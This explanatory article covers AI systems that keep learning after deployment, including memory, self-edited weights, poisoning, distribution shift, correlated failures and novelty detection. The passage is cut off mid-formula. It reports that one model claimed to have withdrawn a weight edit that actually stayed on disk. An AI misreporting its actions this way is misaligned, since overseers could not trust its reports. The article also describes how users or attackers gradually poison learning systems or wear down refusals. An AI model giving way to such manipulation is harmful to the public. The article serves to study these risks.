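# Security of AI systems that keep learning after deployment, and their behaviour in unforeseen events

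## What it means for a deployed system to keep learning

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Most such systems stop learning before release. A developer trains a model, tests it and ships a copy that stays the same until the next version. Other systems keep learning while people use them, which is usually called continual learning. Spam filters adjust to new kinds of junk mail, chatbots keep notes on their users, and a few research systems update their own parameters. Continual learning helps a system keep up with a changing world, but the system in use becomes less like the version that passed the tests. This difference matters most in unforeseen events, meaning situations that neither the training data nor the designers' tests covered. It also matters when someone tries to teach the system something harmful.

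### Training, freezing and going stale

A neural network is made of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The weights start out random. Training software shows the network an example, measures the error in its output and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It finds that direction from the gradient, which measures how the error changes as each weight changes. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, repeats this step an enormous number of times, and the abilities the model gains are stored in its weights.

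After training a model, the developer normally stops adjusting its weights. A model whose weights do not change while it is in use is called frozen. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reduces the life of a conventional model to four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The value of the tests depends on the freezing. Suppose a government institute examines whether a model gives meaningful help with building a biological weapon. Its report stays true after release because users get the same model the institute tested. If the model keeps learning in use, deployment and updating become one continuous process. The institute tested a model M, but users meet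 M′, then M″, and so on, so the report can go out of date without anyone making a bad decision.

A frozen model becomes outdated as the world changes. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that finished training in January. The assistant has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats the same mistake on a customer's code after a hundred corrections. Users want such problems fixed, so companies have a strong commercial reason to let their systems learn.

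### Levels of learning

How much a system learns in use depends on what the experience is allowed to change. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, start from a frozen baseline and set three levels of learning above it:

- Frozen: the system treats every query independently and carries nothing over.
- In-context learning (CL1): information builds up within one session, in the stretch of text that the model can take in at once (its context window), and disappears when the session ends.
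- Storage-based learning (CL2): the system writes to an external store, such as a memory file or a document index, and reads from it in later sessions. The weights stay fixed.
- Parameter-based learning (CL3): experience changes the weights themselves, or other parameters of the system, and the change persists.

A little notation shows what these have in common. Call the input *x* and the output *y*, and let *z* stand for the system's internal state: the conversation so far, its stored notes, its weights. The system draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on both,

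*y* ~ *p*(· | *z*, *x*),

and after each exchange an update rule computes a new *z* from the old one, the input, the output and any feedback that came back. In a frozen system *z* never moves, so the same question always meets the same distribution of answers, for every user and on every day. One round of tests can stand for all of them. Once *z* moves, a million users with a million separate histories have a million different systems, and the test before release examined only the starting point from which they all departed.

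A system's input may also depend on its earlier outputs. For example, a recommender that learns from clicks has already selected the items people could click on. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard such feedback loops as the harder case and want evaluators to study how a system may change after release, not just its state at release.

A system can learn even if the model inside it is frozen. An ordinary chatbot with a memory feature has fixed weights but still belongs to CL2. Writers disagree over whether this counts as learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights and treats memory as looking things up. Transformer compares a chatbot with memory to the amnesiac hero of the film *Memento*, who can only check his notes. The wider definition, which includes memory, is better for questions of safety because a false note can change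 a system's later behaviour just as a changed weight can, although the note is far easier to remove.

### Retraining, online learning and memory

People often use the phrase "the AI learns from its users" for three different practices. In scheduled retraining, a developer collects data, which may include records of use, trains a new version separately from the live service, tests it and then releases it. In online learning, the live system's weights change as data arrive, one example or small batch at a time. In a system with memory, the weights stay the same, but the system stores text or other records that the model reads later.

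| | How fast behaviour changes | Who shares the change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | At each release, from hours to many months apart | Every user of the new version | Put the previous version back into service |
| Online learning | With each example or small batch | Everyone served by the same copy of the weights | Restore a copy saved before the bad data came in, and lose what the model has learned since |
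| Memory | From the next turn or the next session | Usually one user or organisation; everyone, if the store is common | Delete the entry and whatever the system derived from it |

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases from continual learning because a developer has to decide on each one. This distinction is clear when releases come twice a year, but less clear when a developer retrains a model on its users' reactions several times a day. The developer still numbers and tests each version, but has only a few hours for the test, and the model's behaviour follows its users almost as closely as it would with online learning.

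Weights and notes differ most in how easily a change can be undone. Someone can delete a harmful document from a store, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights while leaving the rest intact. The operator can go back to an older copy of the weights (a rollback) if it kept one and can tell when the trouble began.

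Memory can be messier in practice than the table suggests. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise* relays an investigation by TIME magazine into Muse, Meta's personal assistant. Muse updates its profile of a user every hour from chats, messages and emails. Asking it to forget something does not necessarily remove the original message. Its internal instructions also allow it to pass on "de-identified lessons" beyond the individual user, including which kinds of nudges persuade people. Meta did not dispute the findings, but says that it removes identifying information first and that Muse assistants do not share a user's data with one another. A general lesson drawn from one person's conversations can still reach other people's assistants, and deleting the first person's notes would not obviously remove it from them.

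### What exists at the end of 2026

The oldest learning systems in wide use are narrow. Mail providers update spam filters on the messages that people mark as junk, banks update fraud filters as criminals change their methods, and video and shopping sites update recommenders on clicks and purchases. Some operators retrain on a schedule, others update the model continuously as data arrives, and many do both. Assistants with memory are now ordinary consumer products. The company Cursor has retrained a coding model on its users' reactions in cycles of about five hours.

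However, no developer appears to have released a frontier model (one of the most capable general models) whose weights learn from conversations. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not arrived for such models and was still fairly far off. Releases since then still look like separate new models rather than continuous updates to existing ones. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies in ten days, each with its own name and identifier. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November with knowledge that ends in June. This evidence is decent but not conclusive, because companies disclose little about how often they change the models behind their products.

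Researchers are moving towards models whose weights change during use. According to Transformer, Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a frozen core, and the module adjusts its own weights in real time when it receives surprising input. On 27 October 2026 Google Research presented a method called sleep. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model first holds new information in short-term components while it works. It then stops taking input and moves that information into fresh, slower-changing parameters, so that new facts do not overwrite old ones. Finally, it trains on examples it generated itself. In a test where the model learned one unfamiliar language after another, it retained almost all of the earlier ones. Google has not put the method into a product.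 If it did, it could use the pause, which pure online learning lacks, to test the changed model before putting it back to work.

### Models that take part in changing their own weights

In the systems described so far, engineers decide how experience changes the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that leaves part of this decision to the model. In SEAL's inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes study notes on it, mostly implications of what the passage states, and a short training run on those notes changes the weights. The changed model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop rewards the notes that led to the best answers, so the model gradually gets better at writing notes it can learn from.

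A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training on a passage, and only 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training with SEAL's notes raised this to 47.0%, slightly more than with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model (46.3%). But when Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. The method also needs a set of questions with known answers for every passage, which ordinary conversations do not provide.

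It is still an open question whether a model can accumulate facts in its weights at all. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (July 2026) reports experiments that wrote invented facts into models and tracked them through 20 to 100 later writes. Models trained on a bare statement of a fact could recite it but were much worse at using it. Training on varied restatements shrank that gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

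A more radical idea is for a model to edit weights directly, with no training run. In early November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fixed a known fault in a small language model this way. Hindustan Times reported that the models it repaired were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher not involved in the work, thought it likely that Astra could make such repairs only because its training had included earlier experiments by people.

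Two weeks later, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) published *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave an openly available model with 27 billion weights a set of maths problems, along with the model's graded answers to them, and a programming workspace in which it could read and overwrite its weights. The model had twenty chances to run itself and compare the edited version with the original. The workspace blocked all gradient-based training. Many of the model's failures were unfinished answers in which it reached the result and then repeated a sentence until it hit the length limit.

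In the main series of eight sessions, the researchers' software checked each proposed edit once on problems the model could not see, and the model then submitted the edit or withdrew it. It withdrew in five sessions. The three submitted edits were tested on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. They raised accuracy from 57.2% by 6.6, 4.0 and 0.5 points, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant. The best edit made the same change to one setting in 48 layers. It cut the share of unfinished answers from 33.6% to 26.1%, a drop about as large as the gain in accuracy, so it seems to have helped mainly by getting the model to finish its answers. However, 182 answers were right only without the edit, compared with 439 that were right only with it.

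Fan and colleagues write in their abstract that accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions. The chart does show this, but the claim is misleading about the process, because every session started again from the original weights and differed only in its random seed. Each submitted edit replaced the one before, and the gains happened to arrive in the order 0.5, 4.0, 6.6. If the seeds had come in the opposite order, the same three edits would have made the chart fall. They have shown that a model can sometimes find a useful change to its own weights, but not that such improvements build on one another.

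The failures are at least as informative for anyone considering deploying such a system. A version with 2 billion weights made no edit. The 4-billion version broke itself in its own tests and withdrew its edit only at the end. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. In another task, the 27-billion model repaired a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged with random noise, bringing it from 0% to 33%. It found the damaged part correctly but also changed nineteen other parts, and its fix to the damaged part alone would have given 55%. In one early session, the model announced that it was withdrawing its edit, but the software never ran the code in its last message, so the edit stayed on disk and a company that trusted the announcement would have shipped the wrong weights.

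These results come from one team and one family of models. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a piece from that outlet's automated newsroom, reported no independent replication as of 26 November. The experiments measured accuracy and whether answers finished, but not whether an edited model still refuses what the original refused. Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every self-made model before use, after an evaluation of its safety and task performance.

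### Reliability, safety and security

Understanding the risks of these systems requires distinguishing between reliability, safety and security. A system is reliable if it keeps working as well as it did in testing, safe if it does not cause harm when nobody is attacking it, and secure if an attacker cannot cause harm through it.

A bank's fraud filter can illustrate the difference between reliability, safety and security. The filter is reliable if it catches as much fraud in June as it did in January. If a flood hits a town and hundreds of customers suddenly buy generators and book hotel rooms far from home, blocking their cards would be an unintended failure of safety. If a gang makes small, harmless purchases for weeks to get the filter used to a pattern it plans to exploit later, that is a security problem. Supplying data to change what a system learns is called poisoning.

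If the filter is frozen, the bank can give these problems to different people. The gang's patient purchases achieve nothing, because the filter isn't learning from them. If the filter keeps learning, the bank can no longer treat the problems separately. After the flood, the filter should quickly learn that the strange purchases are legitimate. But the gang's purchases come through the same channel and look much the same, unusual at first and followed by no complaint. An update rule that adapts fast enough to help the flooded town also helps the gang, and one cautious enough to stop the gang leaves people without a working card. Extra evidence, such as a news report of the flood, can help, but the transactions alone may not contain it. A learning system most needs to learn from data that differs from what it already knows, and an attacker can supply such data too.

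Language models have the same difficulty. In one scenario from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an assistant refuses a request and the user objects that he is a security professional who needs the answer for his work. Such claims are mostly true. A model that learns from user satisfaction picks up the pattern and refuses less often, even without an attack, but an attacker can also make the same claim. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise describe harm from both honest use and attacks. A medical system that learns from sympathetic conversations may become less careful about patient privacy, even if every user is honest. An attacker could also use a series of innocent-looking chemistry lessons to gradually change what a tutoring system will refuse.

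Learning also changes how long an attack lasts and how far it reaches. When someone talks a chatbot that doesn't learn into misbehaving, the effect is usually limited to that conversation. If the system stores the conversation in memory, the effect can return in later sessions, and if it uses the conversation to update shared weights, the effect can reach other users. When harm is discovered, investigators have to work out whether it came from the original training, ordinary use or deliberate manipulation, and the weights contain no record of the source.

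## Why average accuracy says little about unforeseen events

Developers usually sum up a test in one number, the share of cases that the system got right. This average gives every case the same weight, whether an error causes a short delay or a death. Unforeseen events make up so few of the cases that a system could fail on all of them with almost no effect on its score. The problem is worse for a system that keeps learning, because a developer may use the same number after every update to decide whether the new version is better.

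### Counting harm instead of errors

A more useful measure here is expected harm, the average damage per case. For each kind of situation, multiply how often it occurs by how often the system gets it wrong and by what an error costs, then add up the results:

expected harm = sum over situations of (frequency × error rate × cost of an error)

Accuracy uses the first two factors and leaves out the cost. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the "residual risk" of robots and self-driving cars in much the same way, as the expected damage score over all the scenarios the machine may meet. If every unsafe scenario scores 1 and every safe one scores 0, residual risk is the failure rate. It also reflects cost if worse scenarios get higher scores.

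Suppose one case in a thousand is novel. System A is right on 99% of familiar cases but 20% of novel ones. System B is right on 97% of familiar cases and 90% of novel ones. An error on a familiar case does 1 unit of harm.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 98.9% | 97.0% |
| Expected harm per case if a novel error also costs 1 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Expected harm per case if a novel error costs 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

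With equal costs, A does about a third of the harm that B does. If novel errors cost a thousand times as much, A does six times the harm of B, and nearly all of it comes from one case in a thousand. The ranking turns where A's advantage on familiar cases (2 percentage points) exactly offsets B's advantage on novel ones (70 points):

cost ratio = (0.999 × 0.02) / (0.001 × 0.70) ≈ 29

A is the better choice when the ratio is below 29, so whether average accuracy misleads depends on the use. A bad film recommendation does about as much harm in unusual circumstances as in ordinary ones. In a chemical plant, an ordinary control error may waste some material, while an error during an unfamiliar fault could cause an explosion, so the ratio could easily exceed 29.

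The turning point also depends on how common novel cases are. If they make up one case in 100,000, a novel error has to do about 2,900 times as much harm as a familiar one before B is better. If they rise to 3% of all cases, B is better even when both kinds of error are equally harmful. A flood, a pandemic or an attacker can cause such a rise within days. He and colleagues separate conditions that do not depend on the system, such as the weather, from those that do, such as people trying to break its safety measures. They recommend assuming a reasonable worst case for the second group. An attacker who finds a weakness in A can supply the same novel case repeatedly, so the risk cannot be judged from how often that case occurs naturally.

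Ordinary learning tends to push a system towards A, because nearly all its feedback comes from familiar cases. An update that turned B into A would raise average accuracy by almost two points, so a developer who checked only the average would approve it.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

The tests do not cover unforeseen events, so a real developer doesn't have the figures of 20% and 90% and can't solve the problem by measuring accuracy on novel cases separately. One alternative is to run the system for a long time and wait for rare events to occur.

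Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, calculated how long this would take for deaths caused by self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths in the United States for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a driverless car were exactly that dangerous. Its chance of completing one mile without a death would be *R* = 0.9999999891, and its chance of completing *n* such miles in a row would be *R*ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that a new car is at least as safe as human drivers, the tester needs a run so long that a car this dangerous would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

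*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years, or 275 million miles, without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Showing that they are 20% safer would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the first test would take only 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Test driving can therefore establish the rate of common failures much sooner than that of rare ones.

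At the same pace, a larger fleet of 3,000 cars would need only five months. However, the formula assumes that every mile tests the same car on the same kinds of road. If the developer changes the software every two weeks, those five months cover about ten versions, each driven for a tenth of the miles. Kalra and Paddock point out that checking a change in performance takes many millions of miles of its own. The developer can add the versions' miles together only by assuming that no update made the car more dangerous, which is what the test was supposed to show.

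Simulators can produce far more miles, but their scenarios reflect what their builders expect, so a flood that nobody thought to model never occurs in them. He and colleagues warn that this can make a system look safer than it is. They want developers to prove that the failure rate stays below a fixed limit, and mention one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft. By RAND's formula, showing this through flying alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure.

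The Good-Turing estimate uses a record of past events to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If the record contains *N* events, and *N*₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, the estimate is *N*₁/*N*. This works because an event removed from the record at random has an *N*₁/*N* chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new compared with the *N* − 1 events that remain. The next event is compared with *N* events instead of *N* − 1, so its chance of being new is about the same.

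For example, if a fleet operator has logged 10,000 events and ten kinds appear only once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 0.1%, the frequency assumed for Systems A and B. The estimate does not show how the system will behave in the new event or how serious an error will be. It also depends on what counts as a kind, since a fallen tree and a fallen lamp post could count as one kind or two. Finally, it assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones. A hospital could not have worked out the chance of the COVID-19 pandemic from its 2019 admissions, for instance.

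### When every copy fails at once

Adding up errors to estimate expected harm ignores when they happen, but timing matters if thousands of copies run the same software, because the harm from each failure then depends on how many others happen at the same time. Suppose that 10,000 copies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and a small repair crew can keep up. If they fail only in the same rare event, all 10,000 fail on one day, about once every 27 years on average. The long-run average is one failure a day in both cases, but the small crew could not handle 10,000 failures at once.

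Ordinary errors are closer to being independent of each other, because each depends on the details of a particular input. An unforeseen event can reach every copy of a system at once, and every copy has the same gap in its training, so they can fail together. For example, a San Francisco blackout in December 2025 stalled many of Waymo's driverless taxis.

COVID-19 took American hospitals by surprise in the spring of 2020, when many of them were using the Epic Sepsis Model. The model looks for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 and lined up the hospitals' records by the date of their first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) set off an alert on an average day. Three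 weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 patients (21%) did. Staff were getting 43% more alerts with 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April after nurses reported that there were too many.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so these figures don't show that it fell. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the alerts may have been correct. But even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward, and many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, not COVID-19. The extra work reached many hospitals within the same few weeks, when staff had little time to spare, though the pattern varied more among small hospitals than large ones. Hospitals could not have predicted this extra work from the model's accuracy in 2019.

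Using models from several companies helps only if the models fail on different things. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the problem in 2021. Each organisation may sensibly adopt the same scoring rule, but the shared failures can leave society worse off than if everyone had relied on noisier, independent judgements.

Language models from competing companies seem to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Shared training data from the internet is one plausible reason. Some of the agreement probably arose because a few of the answers had leaked into the training data, as the pattern of the errors suggests.

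*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds the more general caution that two models can agree more often than their accuracy predicts, even if neither influenced the other or shared its training. For example, two models might both get the easy half of a test right and the hard half wrong. Each scores 50%, so if they were independent they should agree half the time, but they agree every time. Whether the cause is shared training or hard questions, the second model is no help to someone who needs a second opinion during an emergency. The cause does affect the remedy, because training a model on different data could break a shared habit but would not make a hard question easy.

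Continual learning may make copies of a system fail in more varied ways if each copy has its own memory, but in more similar ways if they all share the same updated weights.

### What happens to accuracy when the data change

Researchers can't stage a real unforeseen event, but they can train a model on data from one source and test it on data from another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten such tests from practical tasks. In one, a model looks for tumours in slides of breast cancer tissue. It was right on 93.2% of new slides from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but on only 70.3% from a hospital it had not seen, where staff stained and photographed the tissue differently. In another, a model that flags toxic online comments had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but only 56.0% on comments about the demographic group it handled worst.

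Koh and colleagues also checked whether accuracy fell because the new data were harder. On several of the datasets, models trained on a mixture of old and new data did well on both, so the shift itself caused the drop. Three training methods designed for such shifts brought little improvement except on the toxic comments. But the ten tests do not show how common such drops are, because they were chosen from datasets on which accuracy fell. Koh and colleagues left out others, including restaurant reviews and road scenes, where a change of users or places made little difference.

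Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provided the best evidence in favour of average accuracy a year later. In *Accuracy on the Line*, they evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple older methods to large neural networks, on both familiar and shifted data. They plotted the two scores against each other on a scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and for many shifts the points fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 image models tested on a remake of a standard picture collection, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models. The models still did worse on the shifted data, but those that did better on familiar data reliably did better on shifted data too.

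The tumour slides were an exception. Models that scored 95% on slides from the familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on slides from the new one. The relationship can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments in which many training examples had wrong labels. The models that scored highest on familiar data did worst on shifted data, unless training stopped before they memorised the wrong labels. This may matter for systems that learn from their users, because users mislabel data when they press the wrong button or approve a wrong answer.

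Systems A and B do not follow the line, since the one that is better on familiar cases is much worse on novel ones. Where the line holds, the system with the higher average accuracy is also better on novel cases, although its average still overstates how well it will do on them. Where the line does not hold, as with the tumour slides, the average is little help to a buyer choosing between systems. The buyer cannot know in advance whether the line will hold for an unforeseen event.

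Language models learn from far more varied data, but they can still do worse on unfamiliar requests than models trained on similar ones. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested this using a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024. They trained 81 versions of three small open models, each on requests from one period, group of users or place. Each version then answered requests from a different period, group or place, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of a model trained on data from that source. Across 192 pairings, the model facing unfamiliar requests lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the requests came from a different group of users.

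A loss rate of 73% should be compared with 50%, because two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that were not ties. It does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. The models had only 7 to 14 billion weights, and frontier models may be less sensitive. The result also supports updating models, since the winning models had learned from the people they were serving. But a developer can retrain on new requests only after they start to arrive, which is too late for the first hours of an unforeseen event.

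A summary score can hide part of the loss in performance on unfamiliar data. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) withheld one type of text at a time from the training of a program that detects machine-written text. In all ten rounds, the program did clearly worse on the type it had not seen. These losses looked much smaller on a common score that covers every possible threshold for flagging a text than they did at a single fixed threshold. A school that uses a detector has to pick one threshold, so it would experience the larger loss.

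### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting is a good test of current AI because records are often broken and anyone can check forecasts afterwards. Traditional forecasting models solve physical equations that hold whether or not a record is broken. AI models learn from a few decades of past weather, so a record-breaking heatwave is hotter than anything in their training data for that place and time of year. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models were worse than physics-based ones at predicting record heat, cold and wind.

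In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with the main European physics-based model on 708 forecast runs from 2022. They found that which type of model forecast records better depended on the scoring. The physics-based model tended to do better when they scored only the occasions when a record fell. The AI models generally did better when the score also penalised forecasts of records that never came. The AI models predicted too few extremes and so missed real ones, while the physics-based model raised more false alarms.

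The misses probably come from how the models are trained. Developers often train them to minimise the average squared error, which favours forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes. When a record is possible but unlikely, the forecast with the lowest average error is usually not a record. Scoring only the records that occurred has the opposite fault, because a forecaster who predicted a record every day would do well. One of the scores that Biegert and colleagues used penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres might want the reverse, since opening them unnecessarily does far less harm than an unexpected heatwave. Misses and false alarms therefore need to be weighted separately, as do errors on familiar and novel events.

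Newer AI models that give a probability for each outcome instead of a single value further weaken the case against AI. According to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), such models missed far fewer episodes of record heat than the European physics-based system did. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes, and argues that a fair test would check whether the forecast gave the record a meaningful probability. A system can evidently handle some conditions that were absent from its training data. However, a record temperature is a higher value of a variable already in that data, so these results are weaker evidence about events of a new kind, such as a disease that no patient in the training data had.

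### When ordinary errors matter more

In many uses, ordinary errors cause most of the harm. Kalra and Paddock cite official American figures that attribute more than 90% of crashes to human error, such as speeding or misjudging what another driver will do. Alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. A driverless car that avoided these mistakes could save many lives even if it handled strange situations worse than a person does. A death during a blackout is as bad as a death on an ordinary road, so the ratio of harm per crash is about 1, far below the 29 at which B overtakes A.

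This supports releasing such cars before anyone has proved them safe in rare events. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that cars released early might reach the standard of an average human driver sooner and so save more lives overall. It also gives the counterargument that public anger over a crash could stop the whole industry, a harm that deaths per mile do not measure. The 90% figure also covers only human errors, so it does not show that a machine would avoid them without making new ones.

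Average accuracy is a sensible basis for choosing a system when each error does limited damage, people can correct it, and errors in different places are mostly unrelated. Spam filters, film recommendations and most translation meet these conditions. Average accuracy is least useful for systems that control something dangerous, run in many identical copies or face attackers who can choose the input.

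A developer can sometimes use both A and B. If a novelty detector could tell familiar cases from novel ones perfectly, A could handle the familiar cases and B the rest. If each error on a novel case counts as 1,000 units of harm, expected harm would then be 0.11 per case, compared with 0.13 for B alone. But if the detector missed more than about 3% of the novel cases and passed them to A, the pair would do more harm than B alone.

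## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and falling back

A novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, scores how unusual each input is and compares the score with a threshold. The main system carries on as normal unless the score exceeds the threshold, in which case the system can abstain, hand the case to a person, or switch to a fallback, meaning a simpler or safer behaviour. For example, a bank's fraud filter might leave a strange purchase undecided, send it to a clerk, or apply a fixed spending limit.

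The detector's threshold has to balance missed novel cases against false alarms. System A is better on familiar cases, and system B is better on the one case in a thousand that is novel. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the novel cases and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. In 100,000 cases it raises 99 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 51 is correct. If an alarm switches the case to B, the false alarms add little harm, because B is nearly as good as A on familiar cases. Expected harm is then about 0.118 per case, compared with 0.13 for B alone. If every alarm goes to a person instead, someone has to review about 51 cases for each novel one found.

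He and colleagues point out that rare, complex cases are hard to identify without either missing many or raising many false alarms. A developer can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary data before release, but not the miss rate for unforeseen events.

### Scoring how unusual an input is

The score that takes the least computation is the model's own confidence. A model that sorts pictures into cats and dogs gives each answer a percentage, and if the highest percentage is low, the picture may be unfamiliar. But the percentages must add up to 100, so the model still divides them between cat and dog when shown a lorry, and it can give nearly all of them to one answer. In a simple two-way model, a weighted sum *s* of the input's measurements gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−*s*) that the picture shows a cat. An ordinary cat with *s* = 3 gets 95%. An object whose measurements are ten times as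 large as that cat's has *s* = 30 and gets more than 99.999999999%, although it is nothing like any cat in the training data.

Another score measures how far the input is from the training examples, usually by comparing the model's internal summaries of them. This can detect the lorry, but it depends on which details the summaries keep. A photograph of a junction with its traffic light switched off differs in only a few pixels from one with the light on, yet a driver has to behave differently, while fog changes every pixel and may only require driving slowly.

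A developer can also train several models and measure how much they disagree. Asking a language model the same question several times and comparing the answers gives a similar signal. But models that learned from the same data can give the same wrong answer, just as the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini tended to be wrong together.

Continual learning complicates all of these scores, because the detector must either keep learning too or stay fixed. A detector with a fixed record of what is normal raises more and more false alarms as the world changes, but if the record is updated with new data, patient fraudsters can shift it just as they can shift the fraud filter.

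### When detection cannot be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether a better method could avoid such failures altogether. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets ever closer to the best detector available to it as the number of examples grows. The algorithm must do this for every kind of unfamiliar data in a chosen set and for any share of unfamiliar inputs.

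If the set contains every possible kind of data, no algorithm can do it, as long as there is more than one detector to choose from. The trouble comes from inputs that could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Let *u* be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues proved that learning requires

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − *u*) × lowest error on familiar data + *u* × lowest error on unfamiliar data

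The right-hand side can be zero because a detector that flags nothing can be perfect on familiar data alone, and one that flags everything is perfect on unfamiliar data alone. But if some familiar and unfamiliar inputs look the same, every detector makes mistakes on the mixture, so the left-hand side is above zero.

Suppose a fifth of familiar inputs look the same as a fifth of unfamiliar ones, and let *u* be the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar. If *u* is 0.1%, accepting all the ambiguous inputs as familiar gives an error rate of 0.02%, while flagging them all gives almost 20%. If *u* is 90%, accepting them gives 18% and flagging them gives 2%. The training data contain no unfamiliar examples and hence no information about *u*, so the algorithm produces the same detector in both cases and is bound to be badly wrong in one of them. This is a particular problem in unforeseen events,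 because a flood or a blackout can raise *u* from almost nothing to most of the inputs within hours.

Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar data never look the same. This result applies if the detectors have limited complexity but can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but so large that meeting this condition offers little practical reassurance. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to a common score that needs no threshold, the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

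Detectors can still be useful. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that different uses need different detectors and that nobody should expect a universal one. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) observe that detection works reasonably well in practice, and they relax the definition of learnability. Roughly, the stricter definition requires one amount of training data to be enough for every permitted case, while theirs lets the amount vary from case to case. Several of the negative results then become positive. This helps explain why detectors often work, but a developer doesn't know which case an unforeseen event will present, and so can't tell whether the training data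 were enough.

### Adjusting to mistakes as they arrive

Software can also adjust for its errors without identifying their cause. Conformal prediction uses past errors to put an interval around a forecast. If a power company's demand forecasts were wrong by more than 50 megawatts 10% of the time, it can give each new forecast as plus or minus 50 megawatts and expect demand to fall outside that range about 10% of the time. This works only while new errors resemble past ones.

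In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès removed that assumption by changing the error allowance after every forecast:

*a*(*t*+1) = *a*(*t*) + *g* × (*a* − err(*t*))

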